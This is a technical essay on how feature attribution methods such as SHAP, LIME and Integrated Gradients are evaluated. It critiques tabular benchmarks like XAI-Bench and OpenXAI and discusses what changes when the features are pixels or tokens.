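# Evaluating explanation methods for language models and computer vision: extending tabular benchmarks to text and images

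## What is a feature attribution, and what would make one correct?

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each part, or feature, of an input to a machine-learning model. Each score estimates how much that feature contributed to one output of the model. The features depend on the type of data. When a bank's model turns down a loan application, the features are the columns of a table, and an attribution might give −0.30 to existing debt, −0.05 to a short time in the current job and +0.10 to income. When an image classifier labels a photograph "horse", the features are pixels, and software usually draws their scores over the picture as a heat map. When a text classifier rates a film review as positive, the features are tokens (words or parts of words). "Superb" might get a high score, "the" a score near zero and "slow" a negative one.

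The explanations for the loan, the photograph and the review all take the same form: a list of numbers, one for each part of the input. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) points out that real data come with no true explanations to check these numbers against. Researchers have built benchmarks that score attributions on tables, where the features are columns. Whether the same approach can work for text and images depends on what makes an attribution correct.

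### How the main methods compute their scores

Write f(x) for the output under explanation, usually the score or probability of one class, and xᵢ for the value of feature i.

The simplest method is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

gᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

One backward pass through a neural network gives all the slopes, so this method takes very little compute. It fails where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays level afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the only feature gets no credit.

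Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. The idea comes from linear models, where practitioners routinely multiply a coefficient by its feature's value to see what drove a prediction. The flat function still gets an attribution of zero, because its slope of zero times the input of two is zero.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and his co-authors proposed as the remedy, needs a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of information. For images this could be a black picture. For text it could be a vector of zeros in place of the numbers by which the network represents each word. The method follows a straight line from x′ to x, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies by the distance the feature has moved:

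IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

On the flat function with x′ = 0, the slope is 1 for half of the route and 0 for the rest, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives the feature a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough to approximate the average.

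SmoothGrad makes many copies of the input with random noise added, computes the gradient for each copy and averages the results. Raw gradients of deep image networks give grainy heat maps, and averaging removes much of the grain. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that averaging the signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, but averaging their absolute values doesn't give the gradient of any smoothed model.

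LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the inside of the model. It switches features off at random, by dropping words from a text or greying out superpixels (patches of similar, neighbouring pixels) in an image. It then runs the model on each altered copy and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores. The choice of what to switch on and off limits what LIME can express. For example, if a classifier calls every sepia-toned picture "retro", no set of superpixels will account for it.

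SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Let the features arrive one at a time, credit each with the change it causes on arrival, and average over every possible order of arrival. For d features this comes to

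φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. An exact calculation needs 2ᵈ values of v, which is out of reach beyond about 20 features, so software works from a sample. KernelSHAP, the best-known version, does this with a regression much like LIME's but with different weights. A trained model usually has no off switch for a feature, so every version must also put some replacement value in the gap.

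Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, image models whose layers produce grids of activations. It takes the last convolutional layer, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, and adds the grids up. It then sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. This gives a coarse map of regions, in which the pixel scores need not add up to the model's output.

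As it processes text, a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, computes attention weights, which set how much information each token draws from every other token. Sarpong and Commey recount a dispute over whether these weights can be read as an attribution. Critics found quite different attention weights that produced nearly the same predictions, so the output does not determine the weights. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that an attention pattern can still be one possible explanation among several, to be tested like any other.

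### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. The heat map for the first, a deep neural network, highlighted the horse and its rider, while the heat map for the second, an older design based on Fisher vectors, mostly highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag (a small watermark). About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed.

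A person asked to explain the label "horse" would point to the animal. That explanation fairly describes what the deep network did, but it is wrong for the Fisher vector classifier, however sensible it looks. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction.

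An odd heat map can come from a faulty attribution method as well as from an odd model, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the models directly by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision considerably but barely changed the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

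Deep networks can do this too. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a version of VGG16, a widely used image network, that predicts "carton" from watermarks in Chinese characters. A text classifier can do the same. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained one to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen examples correctly. LIME showed that it relied on header words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts were from the atheism class.

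Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also rule out using correct labels, since an explanation should work just as well when the model is wrong. They don't accept better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness either. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would do better at their task, while learning nothing about how the model works.

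They also object to treating faithfulness as pass or fail. An explanation simplifies the model, so there will always be some input on which the two disagree. They think it is better to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems right, but it requires a scale for measuring faithfulness, and that scale is unfinished. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because every available test is a proxy that rests on its own assumptions.

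### Ground truth of the data and ground truth of the model

The phrase "ground truth" is similarly ambiguous. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings. The ground truth of the data is the set of features that determine the label in the process that generated the data. In the horse photographs, that is the animal. The ground truth of the model is the set of features that influence the trained model's output, which for the Fisher vector classifier includes the tag.

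They judge explanations by the ground truth of the model, even where the model has picked up a spurious cue, and there is a strong practical case for this. If a benchmark graded heat maps against the animal, a method could get a perfect score by hiding the model's reliance on the tag, which is the fault a user would want an explanation to expose. The two ground truths can differ even when the model is accurate. *AttributionLab* (2023) shows that a network can perform correctly on a specially designed dataset without learning the features its designers intended.

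*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) illustrates the difference with a toy numerical example. A moving company scores applicants with a model that takes two yes-or-no inputs, "is male" and "is good lifter". The model outputs 1 for every man and 0 for every woman, ignoring lifting ability. In the data, 90% of applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the model outputs 1. The average output is 0.9, which leaves 0.1 to divide between the two inputs.

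SHAP as Lundberg and Lee first defined it gives 0.05 to each column. It treats a feature as absent by averaging the model's predictions over applicants who match on the remaining features. Once "is good lifter" is known, the applicant must be a man, so lifting seems to raise the prediction from 0.9 to 1. The arithmetic is correct and the result tells us something about the applicants, but it describes the model falsely and makes a rule that hires on sex alone look half reasonable.

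KernelSHAP fills the gaps with values from everyone in the pool and gives 0.10 to "is male" and nothing to lifting, which matches the model. But to do this, it has to run the model on a woman who is a good lifter, and the data contain no such person. Specialists disagree about which method's drawback is worse. Sarpong and Commey cite researchers who prefer the KernelSHAP approach in almost every case, and others, working on risk management, who distrust scores from inputs that never occur.

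### Different questions, different right answers

Two methods can disagree about a fully known model without either being wrong. For example, the model f = 3a + b outputs 2.3 when a = 0.1 and b = 2. The gradient is 3 for a and 1 for b, so it ranks a first. With zero as the reference for both inputs, the Shapley values are 0.3 for a and 2 for b, because each input adds the same amount whichever is added first. They therefore rank b first. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients give the same scores as the Shapley values.

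The gradient shows which feature would move the output more if both rose by the same small amount, while the Shapley value measures how much of the 2.3 came from each. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. Capital in ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, and someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The next dollar should go to the second investment because it pays tenfold, but the first supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000.

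This matters when a benchmark scores explanations against a known answer. For linear models, benchmarks often use the coefficients as that answer. Here the coefficients are 3 and 1, so the Shapley ranking would count as an error. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) objects that coefficients are the same for every input, and discusses coefficient times value as an alternative. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise rejects gradients as the known answer for methods that divide up an output. The sensible rule, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), is to compare sensitivity scores with each other and contribution scores with each other.

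Contribution methods can still give different results when features interact. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a reference of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight path from the reference to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature half, because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, call preferring one result "somewhat subjective". The choice of reference also affects the attribution. For the product x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly when it starts from (0, 0), but gives it all to x₂ when it starts from (1, 0).

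Some researchers have hoped to settle such disputes with axioms. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods of a certain additive form, only the Shapley value has three desirable properties. Sundararajan and colleagues argued similarly that Integrated Gradients is unique. Others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) replaced those claims with new theorems in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. But each theorem starts from a class of methods chosen in advance, and the hiring example shows that the Shapley axioms don't specify what it means for a feature to be missing. A score can be correct or incorrect only relative to a stated question and, for contributions, a stated reference.

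### Three ways to test an attribution

Researchers test attributions against a known answer, by perturbation, or against human marks.

To compare attributions with a known answer, researchers set up a case where they know how the model uses its inputs. The model may be a formula like 3a + b, a network with hand-set weights, or a classifier shown to use a planted cue. Such cases give the clearest test of a method, but the results may not hold for ordinary models. *AttributionLab*, which uses hand-designed networks, warns that testing only on such networks could bias the results.

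A perturbation test alters or removes the features that an attribution ranks highly and measures how the output changes. Cutting the tag out of the horse photographs was one such test. Perturbation tests work on any model and don't require a known correct attribution. But the output may drop because the damaged input is unlike anything the network was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017.

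Human marks are outlines that people draw around an object, or snippets of text, called rationales, that they select to support a label. The test measures how much the high-scoring features overlap with these marks, so it measures plausibility. Sarpong and Commey note that an attribution can match the marks perfectly and still be unfaithful. A faithful attribution can also score badly. A heat map that correctly attributed the Fisher vector classifier's decision to the tag in the corner would score close to zero against an outline of the horse.

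## How do benchmarks for tabular data score explanations?

Two benchmarks set the pattern for scoring attributions on tables. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale et al., 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a set of artificial tables whose statistics are fully known. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley et al., 2022) presented a benchmark built mostly on real tables from lending, medicine and criminal justice. SHAP beats LIME on most of XAI-Bench's scores but loses badly on most of OpenXAI's. Much of that reversal arises because the two benchmarks define a correct answer differently.

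### XAI-Bench and its known distributions

One way to compute v(S) in a Shapley value is to average the model's output over the rows that match the applicant on the features in S. A real table may have no other row that matches an applicant on ten columns, so researchers can only estimate this average, sometimes very poorly.

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing the columns from distributions with known formulas. In the simplest version, every column follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair of columns has the same correlation ρ. If ρ is 0.5 and one column has the value 2, a second column follows a bell curve centred on 0.5 × 2 = 1. The software can draw any number of values from that curve, run the model on them and average the outputs.

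The labels come from a formula too, such as a weighted sum of the columns, a set of step functions, or a mixture of cosines and exponentials. The researchers train an ordinary model on the resulting table and explain its predictions.

They then compute five scores. Faithfulness, here a specific metric, redraws each column in turn, given all the others, and correlates the resulting change in output with the attribution scores. Monotonicity adds columns in order of their scores and checks whether the changes in output follow that order. Infidelity adds noise to the input and compares the actual change in output with the change predicted from the scores. ROAR (remove and retrain) retrains the model without the top-ranked columns. GT-Shapley correlates the attribution scores with the true Shapley values. Computing the true values requires an average for every subset of columns. There are 2,048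 subsets for 11 columns, and each additional column doubles the number.

The ranking of methods depends on the metric. For a neural network trained on data with ρ = 0.5 and nonlinear labels, SHAPR, a version of SHAP that accounts for correlated columns, had a GT-Shapley score of 0.930, compared with 0.810 for SHAP and 0.711 for LIME. A greedy method called breakDown came last with −0.127, below random attribution. It came first on monotonicity with 0.562, but this means little because random attribution scored 0.525.

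Most explanation methods score lower when columns are correlated. With independent columns and linear labels, most of them scored above 0.9 on faithfulness. LIME's score fell by as much as 90% when the correlation between columns (ρ) reached 0.99.

SHAPR's lead on GT-Shapley needs careful interpretation because SHAPR estimates exactly what the benchmark treats as the "true" Shapley values by default. Both use conditional averages, which gave half the credit to lifting ability in the hiring example. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that conditional averages spread credit to correlated columns that the model never uses. Their library also offers a version that treats the columns as independent, which they recommend for questions such as why a model denied a loan. Sarpong and Commey warn that the two versions can contradict each other on credit data, where age, tenure and account balance tend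 to rise together.

XAI-Bench can also imitate a real table. For a dataset of wines with 11 measured properties, the researchers generated new rows with the same correlations between properties and labelled each row according to the most similar real wines. SHAP again scored higher than LIME on faithfulness, at 0.534 to 0.368. The researchers accept that there is "almost certainly a gap" between such simulated data and real data.

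### The A, B, C, D objection

An easier way to get an answer key is to use the formula that produced the labels. In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) built a generator with three kinds of columns: informative ones that determine the label, redundant ones that are random mixtures of the informative ones, and noise. When they added two redundant and two noise columns to a two-column table and trained a new network, SHAP's scores changed considerably, even though the label formula stayed the same. But we can't tell from the formula whether SHAP was wrong or the new network used the redundant columns.

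Agarwal and colleagues make this a general objection, which they credit to earlier work by Lukas Faber and others. Suppose the labels depend only on columns A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model trained on this table may base its predictions on C and D and still be very accurate. A faithful explanation of that model will identify C and D as important, but a benchmark that uses the label formula as ground truth will mark it wrong, because the formula describes the data rather than the model.

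They raise this objection against XAI-Bench, among others, which seems only partly fair. XAI-Bench computes its Shapley values from the trained model's outputs, so the "true" values would be different for a model that used C and D instead. Its weakness, as described above, is that conditional averages can assign importance to a column the model doesn't use.

OpenXAI's remedy is a generator called SynthGauss, which works as follows:

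1. It places K cluster centres far apart. The default is 10 clusters in a table of 20 columns, with each centre 6 units from zero along its own column.
2. It scatters rows around each centre, drawing every column independently with variance 1.
3. For each cluster k it draws a mask mₖ of zeros and ones, in which each column has a 25% chance of a one, and a list of weights wₖ between −1 and 1.
4. It computes each row's label from the columns that its cluster's mask lets through, multiplied by their weights.

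The mask is the answer key for every row in the cluster. Because the columns are independent, C carries no information about A, and a model that relied on C would lose accuracy. The appendix proves that the most accurate model possible on such a table must use the features in the answer key, because otherwise a model that did use them would be more accurate.

The theorem implies little about models that perform worse than the best model. OpenXAI's neural network classified 90.3% of the synthetic test rows correctly and its logistic regression 81.8%. Logistic regression has a single list of coefficients, so it can't match ten different masks. The columns are also independent only within a cluster. Across the whole table, a value near 6 in the first column shows that the row belongs to the first cluster. A network needs that information to apply the right weights, even when the mask marks the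 first column as irrelevant.

The published scores don't seem to use the masks as the reference. Plain gradients of the logistic regression match the reference perfectly on the synthetic table, but they rank the columns in the same order for every row, so they couldn't match ten different masks.

### How OpenXAI scores a method

Besides the synthetic table, OpenXAI has seven real ones. The narrowest is COMPAS, with 7 columns about criminal defendants, and the widest is HELOC, with 23 columns about homeowners applying for a line of credit. OpenXAI includes a trained logistic regression and a small neural network with two hidden layers for each table.

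One group of metrics compares an explanation e with a reference e\*. Write T(e, K) for the K columns with the largest scores, ignoring sign. Feature agreement is the share of top columns that the two lists have in common:

feature agreement = |T(e, K) ∩ T(e\*, K)| / K

Rank agreement counts a shared column only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts it only if its score has the same sign in both. Signed rank agreement requires both conditions. Suppose the reference gives −0.9 to debt, 0.7 to income and 0.2 to age, while the explanation gives −0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. For K = 2, feature agreement and sign agreement are both 1, because the top two columns in both lists are debt and income, with matching signs. Rank agreement is 0, because their order is reversed.

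The prediction gaps need no reference. They add a little random noise to some columns and measure how far the predicted probability moves on average:

PGI = E[ |f(x) − f(x′)| ], with noise on the top K columns only

PGU = E[ |f(x) − f(x″)| ], with noise on all the other columns

The prediction gap on important features (PGI) should be high, and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) should be low. The columns run from 0 to 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Categorical columns can't be changed by a small amount, so the software flips them with a probability of about 8%.

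The stability metrics measure how much an explanation changes when the input barely does. Relative input stability is

RIS = max over x′ of ( ‖e − e′‖ / ‖e‖ ) ÷ ( ‖x − x′‖ / ‖x‖ )

where e′ is the explanation of a neighbouring input x′ with the same predicted class. Lower is better. Relative output stability puts the change in the model's output in the denominator, and relative representation stability puts the change in the network's internal activations there.

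Stability has little to do with correctness. An explanation method that gave every applicant the same scores would be perfectly stable, even if they were wrong. SmoothGrad matches the reference almost perfectly on the logistic regressions, but its stability is nearly as bad as that of random scores, probably because it uses random noise. The neighbours differ from the original input by only about 0.00001, and dividing by such a small number turns even slight noise into a huge ratio.

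### Why SHAP does so badly on HELOC

The HELOC task is to predict whether a homeowner will repay within two years. Agarwal and colleagues report these scores for the logistic regression, averaged over 1,000 test applicants:

| Method | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | PGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
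| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.076 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.029 | 0.046 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.039 |

On this evidence SHAP is hardly better than chance, and on rank agreement it is worse. But the appendix states that the reference is the list of the model's coefficients. For a logistic regression with coefficients wᵢ, the gradient of the predicted probability is

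∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x) × (1 − f(x)) × wᵢ

The first two factors are the same for every column, so the gradient necessarily ranks the columns in the same order as the coefficients and gets a perfect score.

SHAP's score for a column depends on the column's coefficient, wᵢ, multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and a reference value. If the applicant's value equals the reference value, the column scores about zero, however large its coefficient. As in the f = 3a + b example, the benchmark marks the ranking by contribution as an error.

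Integrated Gradients gets a perfect score because OpenXAI turns off the method's final step, which multiplies the averaged gradient by the input's distance from a reference input. With that step restored and zero as the reference, Integrated Gradients would rank the columns of a logistic regression exactly as gradient times input does, and its feature agreement would fall from 1.000 to 0.205.

According to the appendix, the figures average over every K from 1 to the full number of columns. Random scores would then agree with the reference about 52% of the time on a table with 23 columns, but the reported figure is 0.149. That fits an average over K = 1 to 6, the top quarter of the columns, and the random scores on the other tables fit the same rule. The comparison between methods still holds, but it concerns only the highest-ranked columns.

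In a logistic regression, the ranking that scores best on PGI is the ranking by coefficient size, so PGI is not an independent check even though it uses no coefficients. Adding a small amount ε to column i shifts the log-odds (the weighted sum from which the model computes its probability) by wᵢ × ε, whatever the applicant's own value. The columns with the largest coefficients therefore produce the largest gaps. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* argues that, for models in general, PGI measures nearly the same thing as LIME and converges to the gradient as the noise shrinks.

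A test that replaced the whole value with the column's average would have the opposite bias. It would shift the log-odds by wᵢ times the value's distance from the average, which is the Shapley value for a linear model with independent columns. XAI-Bench's faithfulness score replaces whole values in a similar way, and SHAP beat LIME on it. We would expect this pattern if each test favoured its own definition of importance, but it isn't proof, because the two benchmarks use different tables and models.

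The results for the neural networks are similar. SHAP had a lower PGI than the plain gradient on seven of the eight tables, and on Adult Income, a census table, it scored 0.068 against 0.069 for random attribution. The exception was German Credit, where SHAP scored 0.063 and the gradient 0.056. German Credit has many category columns, whose values the test flips outright.

The definition of importance probably doesn't account for everything. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compares explanations of logistic regressions with each column's actual contribution to a row's log-odds. This should suit SHAP, but SHAP didn't come first. LIME was the most accurate by Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, while a method called LPI often won on rank correlation. So even with a fairer reference, the winner depended on how the researchers measured similarity.

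### Can a metric avoid taking sides?

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* proposes a metric called AXE. It takes the columns an explanation ranks highest, finds the rows most similar to the applicant on those columns alone, and checks whether the model's predictions for those rows match its prediction for the applicant. AXE uses neither coefficients nor noise.

The paper tests AXE on models that discriminate by race or sex on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generate. A good metric should score an explanation that highlights the protected column above one that highlights a decoy. AXE did so in all ten comparisons. PGI failed in three and PGU in seven, apparently because the models also don't discriminate on the noisy inputs that these two metrics use.

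AXE has a flaw too, because it can reward an explanation for naming a column the model ignores. In the hiring example, every good lifter is a man and the model accepts every man. Matching a good lifter to other applicants on lifting ability alone would therefore predict the model's decision perfectly, so AXE would give a perfect score to an explanation that names lifting ability. AXE measures which columns predict the model's behaviour. This is a third definition of importance, alongside sensitivity and contribution.

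The choice affects real explanations. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an attribution method based on the same idea of prediction. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, both this method and SHAP rank glucose first, but the patient's age lowers the predicted risk according to this method and raises it according to SHAP.

### Tabular benchmarks in 2026

Recent work has not found a single best method either. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tests a new attribution method against four established ones on three artificial tasks. Each task has 5,000 rows and 20 columns, and most of the columns are noise. The answer key for the linear task multiplies each column's weight by the value's distance from the mean, so it gives the column's contribution to the prediction, unlike OpenXAI's key, which gives coefficients.

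The new method takes the gradient, keeps only the directions in which gradients are consistently large across the training data, and multiplies the result by the distance from the mean. It had the highest rank correlation with the key on all three tasks. The ranking of the other methods varied by task. LIME came second on the linear task with 0.696, ahead of SHAP's 0.642, but came last when the labels depended on products of columns, scoring 0.230 to SHAP's 0.466. On the linear task, LIME also picked out the most important columns slightly better than the new method did.

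On two real tables, Katakam removed the top-ranked columns and retrained the model. The five methods scored within about 2% of one another. The new method, which had led on artificial data, was last on Adult Income and third on a table of credit card defaults. Katakam concludes that no single method dominates in all settings.

The A, B, C, D objection applies to the artificial tasks because their answer key comes from the label formula rather than from the network. Katakam reduces the problem by scoring only correctly classified rows. But the networks reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained deliberate noise, so they must have memorised some of the noisy labels, possibly using the noise columns. If so, an explanation that credits those columns could be faithful to the network even though the key counts it as wrong. A method that filters out unusual gradient directions would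 score higher on this test whether or not the network used those directions.

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. The quality of the explanations depended mainly on the complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features, and did not always rise with the model's accuracy. If results vary this much between datasets, a ranking of explanation methods on a few datasets is weak evidence of how they would rank on another.

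### What these benchmarks assume

Agarwal and colleagues write that their methods and metrics are general enough to work on other data, such as text and images. They chose tables first because high-stakes decisions mostly involve tabular data, and because researchers didn't yet understand explanation methods even on simple tables. In the conference abstract of *OpenXAI*, they promised to add text and image datasets in later updates.

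The formulas work on any list of scores, but whether the results are meaningful depends on four properties of tables.

The datasets in these benchmarks have few features. A benchmark can compute exact Shapley values for 11 columns because there are only 2,048 subsets. Rank agreement is also informative because it matters whether a column ranks second or fifth out of 23.

**Each column has the same meaning in every row.** A single list of coefficients can therefore serve as a reference for a thousand rows, and one mask can serve for a whole cluster.

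Tabular data makes it easy to replace a removed feature. The column's mean can stand in for the original value, and small changes can keep the row realistic, since an applicant with slightly more debt is still believable. But the choice of replacement isn't settled. Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) replace removed features with zero in *BEExAI*, a benchmark covering about 50 tables, and call for more research on how this choice affects the scores.

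**The model has a single output to explain.** PGI and PGU measure how much one probability changes, and every agreement score compares one list of attributions with one reference.

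## What changes when the features are pixels or words?

In OpenXAI's table of home loans, each column records the same fact about every applicant. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, pixel 4,012 is always in row 18, near the right-hand edge, but it may show sky in one picture and a horse's ear in the next. The word at a given position in a text varies too. The seventh word of "The film was slow but the ending was superb" is "ending", but adding "Honestly" at the front makes the seventh word "the".

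Some of the reference answers used in tabular benchmarks don't work for images or text, because the same pixel or word position can represent something different in each input. A single list of coefficients can't be the reference for a thousand photographs, and an average score for pixel 4,012 would combine photographs where that pixel is part of the sky with others where it is part of an ear.

A consistent pattern in a method's rankings is also more suspect for text than for tables. If a method usually ranks the debt column first, debt may matter most. A method that usually ranks the last few tokens first may be biased towards that position, although reviews do often end with a verdict. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that attribution methods can favour certain positions, or commas and full stops, when they select the top token. In BERT, an older transformer, the position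 bias arose mostly towards the end of the input.

Text has one unit with a stable identity, the dictionary word, while pixels have no equivalent dictionary. A classifier that only counts words works on a table with one column per dictionary entry, but it loses the word order. *TopEx* (2023) keeps the word order in the model's input and aggregates afterwards. It combines tokens' Shapley values into word scores, then pools the absolute values of these scores over every occurrence of each word.

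### Pixels, patches, tokens and words

Even the score of a single pixel or token combines several scores. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue. A language model represents each token as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a gradient method scores each number. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two common ways of reducing these scores to one, the mean and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Suppose the scores are 0.6 and −0.6 for "slow", and 0.2 and 0.2 for "film". The mean ranks "film" higher, by 0.2 to 0, but the L2 norm ranks "slow" higher, by 0.85 to 0.28.

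Combining tokens into words can change the ranking again. *DePass* (2025) gives an example in which "Catalonia" enters the model as two tokens, "Catal" and "onia". Suppose that, in the prompt "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", "Catal" scores 0.30, "onia" 0.25 and "continent" 0.40 (these scores are invented). Among tokens, "continent" ranks first. If we add the scores for "Catal" and "onia", "Catalonia" gets 0.55 and ranks first. If we take their mean, as *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) does, "Catalonia" gets 0.275 and "continent" ranks first again. Adding preserves the total, but it favours words made up of many tokens.

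The way token scores are combined doesn't always matter. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) combined token scores into a score for each example in a prompt, and found the same overall trend whether it used the sum or the maximum.

The Shapley values of a word's pieces need not add up to the Shapley value of the whole word. Suppose a model outputs 1 if "Catal", "onia" and "continent" are all present, and 0 otherwise. If these are three separate players, each gets a third, so the two halves of "Catalonia" add up to two thirds. If "Catalonia" is a single player, it gets a half and "continent" gets the other half. Both results are correct for their grouping, so Sarpong and Commey warn against directly comparing scores over pixels, superpixels, tokens and words unless the grouping is reported.

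For images, LIME's results depend heavily on how a segmentation algorithm divides the picture into regions, called superpixels. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, found that the parts LIME marked as relevant varied strongly with the algorithm used. On *AttributionLab*'s hand-designed networks, LIME failed a faithfulness test with two segmentation algorithms and passed it with a third.

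In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a network that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices and forms. Quickshift, a standard algorithm, groups pixels into superpixels by colour and position, which fragments the layout of a page. They compared it with plain grids and with boxes drawn around the text, running LIME repeatedly on the same page and correlating the resulting rankings of regions. The average correlation was 0.43 with Quickshift, 0.93 with text boxes and 0.98 with a 4 × 4 grid. Regions that followed the layout also exposed a shortcut that superpixels often obscured. The network relied on identification codes printed on the pages, which were much like the source tag on the horse photographs.

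Part of this gain probably comes from having fewer regions. When the researchers combined text boxes with a background grid, the correlation fell from 0.84 with a 4 × 4 grid to 0.62 with a 30 × 10 grid.

In text, the natural unit may be longer than a word. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "made it worth it", whose meaning belongs to the whole phrase. Their tool lets users group words as they like. In one demonstration, GPT-4o mini declined to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who won't eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences picked out the two relevant sentences. Splitting these into phrases such as "signature and only dish" raised the explanation's fidelity score from 0.77 to 0.96.

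That is a single example, and smaller units are not always better. In a small test on 20 conversations, *Tokengeist* (2026) found that word units suited one attribution method and sentence units suited others. A fair comparison must also account for unit size, since deleting a sentence removes far more text than deleting a word. For this reason, Boyle and colleagues plot their results against the percentage of words removed.

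### What thousands of features cost

OpenXAI's real tables have 7 to 23 columns. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. In ERASER, a benchmark of texts with human-marked rationales, the average document length ranges from 16 tokens in one dataset to 4,761 in another. With one model run for each subset of features and 1,000 runs a second, exact Shapley values would cost:

| Input | Features | Subsets | Time |
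|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS table | 7 | 128 | 0.1 seconds |
| Shortest ERASER texts | 16 | 65,536 | 1 minute |
| HELOC table | 23 | 8.4 million | 2.3 hours |
| Image cut into a 7 × 7 grid | 49 | 560 trillion | 18,000 years |
| Longest ERASER texts | 4,761 | a number with 1,434 digits | out of reach |
| Colour image, every value | 150,528 | a number with 45,314 digits | out of reach |

*shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024), a software library for Shapley values, precomputes the values of every subset only for cases with up to 16 features. For larger cases, it uses models whose structure allows the exact answer to be computed without evaluating every subset.

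The usual alternative is to sample random orderings of the features. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orderings, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. Each ordering needs about one model run per feature, so a hundred orderings take about 2,400 runs for HELOC and 15 million for the image.

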